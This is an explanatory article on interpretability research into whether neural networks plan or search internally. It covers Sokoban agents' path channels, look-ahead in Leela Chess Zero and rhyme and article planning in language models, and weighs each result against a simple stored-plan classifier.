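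To intervene, the researchers made the smallest change to the activations h that would raise the probe's score for an action to a chosen level α. If p is the probe's list of weights, the new activations are

h′ = h + p × max(0, α − p · h) / ‖p‖²

The same formula works on a plain classifier, because the classifier's last layer is in effect a perfect probe for its own output. In the three-class example, the features were (2, 1), "cat" had the weights (1, 0) and a logit of 2, and "dog" won with 2.5. To raise the cat logit to 4, the formula changes the features to (4, 1). The dog logit also rises, but only to 3.5, so the classifier returns "cat".

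The stored-plan classifier would satisfy the whole definition. A probe could predict its third move by adding up, for each direction, the softmax values of all the plans whose third move is in that direction, then picking the direction with the largest total. The prediction is correct when one plan clearly dominates. Raising another plan's logit far enough changes all ten moves. This is consistent with Taufeeque and colleagues' claim, since they distinguish having a plan from searching for one.

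In a separate analysis, the researchers concluded, with low confidence, that the network doesn't search by generating several plans and selecting the one with the highest predicted value. They saw it replace one plan with another, but found no sign of several plans present at once. A probe for the network's estimate of future reward explained 97.7% to 99.7% of the variation when it could use the whole grid, but it was probably just counting the squares that the agent was going to step on. Probes limited to single squares did worse, and their outputs showed no visible pattern of separate values for separate plans. The puzzles that needed more thinking time were also not the ones on which A* had to examine more positions. The researchers acknowledge that these negative results are weak, because the network could search with a scoring rule they didn't look for.

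The same study found that DRC sometimes walks in a circle before it touches a box, even though each move reduces its reward. At the start of such a circle, the F1 score of the box plan was about 51, compared with 68 at similar times in other levels, and it then improved faster than usual. When the researchers made the agent wait six steps first, about three-quarters of the early circles disappeared. The agent therefore seems to walk in circles to gain computing time. A feedforward classifier can't gain time this way, but a network could use the extra time to extend a single plan without comparing it with another.

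A network doesn't need extra time to have a plan. The researchers also trained a feedforward network on Sokoban, and a box probe on all its layers reached an F1 score of 84.5. This network computes its plan from scratch at every move.

### Steering the agent onto a longer route

Bush and colleagues' definition of planning also requires an agent to evaluate its plans by predicting their consequences. They trained probes on their own DRC agent. For each square, one probe predicts the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and another predicts the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Either probe can also output "never". According to *Interpreting planning in model-free RL*, a blog summary of the work, the probes reached F1 scores above 0.8 for the agent and 0.86 for the boxes, on a scale from 0 to 1. Probes given only the level reached about 0.2 and 0.25,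 so most of the original probes' accuracy came from the agent's own computation.

The researchers then built 200 levels in which the agent had a short and a long route to the boxes, and another 200 in which a box had a short and a long route to a target. They added the "never" signal to squares on the short route, and a signal for the right direction to one square at the start of the long route. An intervention counted as a success if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the experiment with random signals of similar size.

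| Layer changed | Agent's route | Random signals | Box's route | Random signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random signals gave very uneven results, with standard deviations above 30 percentage points for the agent's route, so the first-layer gap for boxes is less convincing than the others. The table is still good evidence that the plan controls behaviour, but not that the plan won a comparison. The stored-plan classifier would also switch to a long route if someone lowered the logits of every stored plan that used the short one, provided that its list contained a plan with a long route.

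Testing the agent with extra computation gives better evidence that it builds its plans. Bush and colleagues made the agent wait five steps at the start of 1,000 levels, which gave it 15 extra rounds of computation. The probes' predictions of its later behaviour improved over those rounds. In snapshots from the first 50 million steps of training, the agent began to benefit reliably from waiting only once the probes could read its plans well. Like the behavioural tests of thinking time, this test rules out one-pass classifiers but perhaps not looped ones.

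The evidence for evaluation comes from individual levels. In one, the shortest route for a box runs along a corridor, but a box there would keep the agent from reaching the square it must stand on for the final push. The agent first plans this route and then replaces it with a longer one. In another level, it first plans to push two boxes to the same target, then sends one of them elsewhere. It also forms sensible plans in a level with six boxes, although it had trained with four. The stored-plan classifier could do that only if someone had put a suitable plan on its list.

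These examples show one plan that the agent builds and then corrects. The agent might have had a rival plan at the same time, but the probes were poorly suited to finding it. Each probe is itself an argmax classifier that returns one answer per square. If the network represented both "push right" and "push down" for a box, the probe would return only the stronger one.

### Path channels and competing routes

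*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* avoids this problem by reading the network's memory directly. The memory holds 32 numbers for each square in each layer, which form 96 channels, each a map of the whole level. The researchers inspected all 96 channels by hand and classified 59 as path channels. A high number in a "box right" channel, for example, means that a box on that square will go right. When they erased the memory of the path channels, the network solved 57.6% fewer levels, compared with 10.5% fewer for the other 37 channels. Some of that gap arose because they erased more path channels, but erasing only 37 of them, chosen at random, still led the network to solve 41.3% fewer levels.

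The study lists four components of a search algorithm: a representation of states, a model of which states each action leads to, a rule for deciding what to explore next, and a value function that chooses the final plan. It then looks for counterparts in the weights, and describes a process that works roughly as follows:

1. The first layers place some activity next to boxes and targets.
2. Small grids of weights, the plan-extension kernels, spread this activity one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Weaker kernels allow turns.
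3. Walls add negative activity. The same kernels carry it back along a blocked route and erase the last part, so a different route can grow.
4. Where two directions compete on a square, the stronger one suppresses the other.

To test the third step, the researchers used a level in which the path growing back from the target runs into a wall. Normally the path shrinks back to a junction and continues another way. When they made the negative activity at the wall positive, the network drew its path straight through the wall. They repeated the intervention on cases from 512 levels in which a plan had suddenly weakened next to a square with negative activity. The intervention kept the plan from weakening in 85.1% of cases for channels that store distant moves and 48.9% for those that store moves in the near future. The second figure may be lower partly because negative activity in those channels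 has other uses, such as suppressing rival directions.

The fourth step is the competition between directions. The researchers tested it in a level where a box had two equally good routes, down then right or right then down. Both routes appeared at first with similar strength, and when the researchers cut the connections between the two directions, both stayed active. So in this level, the network had two competing plans at once, which the 2024 study had looked for but not found.

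To test whether the strength of a route is a score, the researchers used a level where one route to the target took 13 moves and the other took 7. They wrote most of each route, including the beginning, into the network's memory, leaving two squares to fill in on each. The network completed both routes and chose the longer one, which had reached the target with more activity. When they left three squares to fill in on the long route and two on the short one, it chose the short route. The network normally chooses short routes only because they tend to be complete first.

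This network fits the wording of the generate-and-evaluate definition, at least in such levels, because it composes two routes, gives each a strength and keeps the stronger. But the selection resembles a race, which the fastest runner wins without a judge scoring anyone. The strength does reflect whether a route has met a wall or reached a target, but not the penalty that training applied to every move.

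The paper describes the strengths as a learned value function and the network as a mesa-optimizer. The evidence for competing plans is stronger than the evidence for an objective, because the preference for short routes comes from the same kernels that produce those routes. Nobody has found a separate criterion that could be replaced to make the network prefer a different kind of route. The paper's account of the algorithm also doesn't explain what determines when the network switches between boxes, or why moving the agent by one square sometimes changes the chosen plan for no good reason.

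A plain classifier would pass the test of cutting connections between rivals, because removing argmax from the three-class example leaves both the cat and dog logits in place. A stored-plan classifier would have more trouble with the wall experiment. Changing its feature for "wall here" might make it choose a plan that goes through the wall, but it would have no partly built route that shrinks square by square when the wall signal is left alone. Plan-extension kernels also encode where a push moves a box, and a stored plan's row of weights doesn't need to encode that. Four other networks that the researchers trained from different starting points had similar kernels, and most had similar competition.

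### Look-ahead in chess

In 2024, before the detailed work on path channels, Jenner and colleagues published the best-known evidence of look-ahead in a chess network. They studied the part of Leela Chess Zero that scores moves directly, without tree search. This part is a transformer with separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so the researchers could examine which squares mattered to its choice of move.

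Researchers ran a chess-playing network on a puzzle and on a slightly altered version with a different best move, then copied the activations for one square from the second run into the first. Doing this for some squares involved in later moves had an unusually large effect on the network's choice of current move, even though nothing had yet happened on those squares. Some attention heads, the units that move information between squares, carried it from the squares of later moves to those of earlier ones. A probe trained on the network's activations predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy.

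"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" claims that Leela represents future moves and uses them to choose its current move, but not that it compares several lines of play. Bush and colleagues likewise describe the result as evidence of look-ahead that leaves open whether Leela can plan more broadly. The probe's 92% accuracy in predicting the best move two turns ahead applies to positions in which Leela finds a single best line. The probe's answers are easy to check in these positions, but positions with several good lines would be more useful for finding competing plans.

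The stored-plan classifier, retrained on chess, would pass the probe test because its winning label contains the later moves. Changing a feature that matters for a later move could also change which plan wins, and therefore the first move. But the classifier has no obvious counterpart to the attention heads that carry information from later moves to earlier ones, so those heads are stronger evidence of calculation.

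Later work on Leela doesn't show that the network compares lines either. The forgotten puzzles in Sandmann and colleagues' 2025 study come closest, because the network's choice of move there nearly always disagreed with its own position scores. A plain classifier's choice never disagrees with its scores, but only because those scores are the logits it chooses from. The 2026 study of knight forks traced one move's score to the parts of the network that produced it. Researchers can trace any logit in any classifier this way, so the result shows where the calculation happens but doesn't establish whether it compares alternatives.

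### Future words in language models

A language model writes one token at a time, so it needs some way to prepare for a later word. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) defines this planning by two conditions. The model must have an internal representation of a future word or idea that causes it to write that word (forward planning). The same representation must also cause the model to write a context that suits the word (backward planning). Being able to read the future word from the activations isn't enough, because a probe could predict many later numbers when a model writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, even though writing them requires no planning.

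One study tested Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue with "an accountant". To choose "an" over "a", the model has to take into account the word that comes after the article. The two smallest models always preferred "a". The largest chose "an" in more than 80% of the sentences that needed it, and the models in between improved with size.

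Hanna and Ameisen found features in the models that stood for "accountant" before the article appeared. Switching such features off made "an" less likely where the model had been right, and multiplying them by five made it more likely where the model had been wrong. Neither change had much effect on sentences that needed "a", the more common article. The effects were much weaker when the researchers held all other features fixed, so the "accountant" feature works largely through other features that promote "an" rather than by raising the logit for "an" directly.

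This satisfies both conditions, but a classifier with a small table could too. The classifier would read the description and return "accountant", and the table would supply "an". If someone changed the label to "banker", the program would write "a banker". The program represents a future word, and that representation causes both the word and the context before it, but the only comparison is the usual argmax over labels.

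Rhyming couplets test planning over a longer distance. Hanna and Ameisen gave the models 985 first lines and asked them to write the second line of each couplet. The 14-billion-parameter model produced a full rhyme about 60% of the time. The researchers then weakened the features for the original rhyme at the end of the first line and strengthened those for a rhyme from another couplet. In the larger models, the new line ended with the new rhyme about 40% of the time.

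The words before the rhyme also changed, but the changes didn't make the new rhyme easier to complete. To test this, Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from both the original and the altered second lines, then steered the model towards the new rhyme. It produced a suitable word about equally often with either beginning. So the models retained information about the rhyme but mostly didn't use it to choose the words leading up to it. In another experiment, with short stories, steering a larger model towards a particular word sometimes made it write a suitable phrase, such as "in the night", but few outputs both did this and stayed coherent.

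Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, studied where in the text language models hold information about a coming rhyme, and whether the models use that information there. They tested models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with up to 70 billion parameters. Probes trained on 1,000 couplets could predict the rhyme from the activations at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. In the largest model of each family, the probes were clearly more accurate there than at the first word of the second line. In the Gemma family, the largest accuracy gap between the two positions rose from 0.11 in the smallest model to 0.38 in the 27-billion-parameter one.

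To test whether the models used this information, Ma and Rui replaced the activations at the line break with those from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, the second line then took the new rhyme in up to 63% of samples (confidence interval 48% to 78%, from five pairs of prompts with 20 samples each). In all the other models, the replacement had almost no effect, even where the probes worked well. Replacing the activations at the last word of the first line did change the rhyme in those models.

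Those other models could at any later point attend directly to the word they have to rhyme with. Gemma-3-27B instead copies information about that word forward to the line break, mostly through five attention heads. When Ma and Rui changed only what these heads carried from the last word, the new rhyme appeared 57% of the time, close to the effect of replacing everything at the line break.

Again, a plain classifier would pass this test. If we replace the features it computed for a photograph of a dog with those from a photograph of a cat, it returns "cat". The couplet experiment is more informative because it shows where the information is and when the model starts to rely on it, but its findings cover only one rhyme.

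A model can represent a future word without comparing it with alternatives. To show a comparison, researchers would have to find at least two possible endings in the model, such as "night" and "light", and show that it selects one because of something it computed about the line each would require. Neither study did this. Finding both words among the active features wouldn't be enough, because a language model's output layer gives every token a logit at every step.

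### Changing what an option leads to

That problem applies to probes in general, because a probe that finds several options inside a network has found something every classifier contains. Probes can also find information that the network doesn't use, as they did at the line break in most of the language models. In the Sokoban network, the probes had picked up some channels that only correlated with the plan. Intervening directly on the path channels changed the agent's moves more reliably than intervening through the probes. For the agent-movement channels, the direct interventions succeeded 53.2% of the time, compared with 20.7% for those through the probes.

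Intervening on an option's score is no better at identifying search, since raising a logit can change any classifier's output, whether or not it searches. A stricter test changes either the network's prediction of an option's result or the criterion it uses to judge results, and checks whether the choice changes accordingly. The lever agent, which prefers cheese when it is hungry and water when it is full, shows how these two changes work together. Suppose an experimenter swaps the agent's two predictions, so that it predicts water from the left lever and cheese from the right. In a separate experiment, she adds 10 to the right lever's score.

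| Agent | Normal choice | Predictions swapped | Right lever's score raised by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry | Left | Right | Right |
| Full | Right | Left | Right |

Swapping the predictions moves the hungry agent to the right lever and the full agent to the left, whereas raising a score can only push both agents towards the same lever. The pattern in the third column would be good evidence that the agent combines a predicted result with a separate criterion. An ordinary classifier has no predicted results to swap.

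A classifier could also pass this test if its input shows which food is behind each lever and it has trained on every combination of food and appetite. Swapping its internal features for the two foods would make it respond as if the scene were different, which would produce the same pattern. The experimenter therefore has to change something that the network computed about an option and that its input did not directly provide. Using combinations that never came up in training also helps. The mushroom program would still pass, as it should if the lever agent does.

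None of the studies ran this full test. The path-channel work came closest to changing a predicted result. Negative activity at a wall in effect marks a route as blocked, and when the researchers reversed it, the blocked route survived. In their experiment with the long and short routes, they also changed which plan won, but they did so by giving one a head start without changing where it led. Bush and colleagues changed the plan itself. The replacements made by Jenner and colleagues could have changed a predicted move, its score or both.

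Hanna and Ameisen came closest to changing the criterion. They gave the model a new target word and checked whether the rest of the line adapted, which it mostly didn't for couplets. A comparable experiment on the Sokoban network would make the agent prefer long routes, or one target over another, without changing how it constructs routes. If the preference can't be changed separately from the kernels, the network may compare plans without having an objective that anyone could read or replace.
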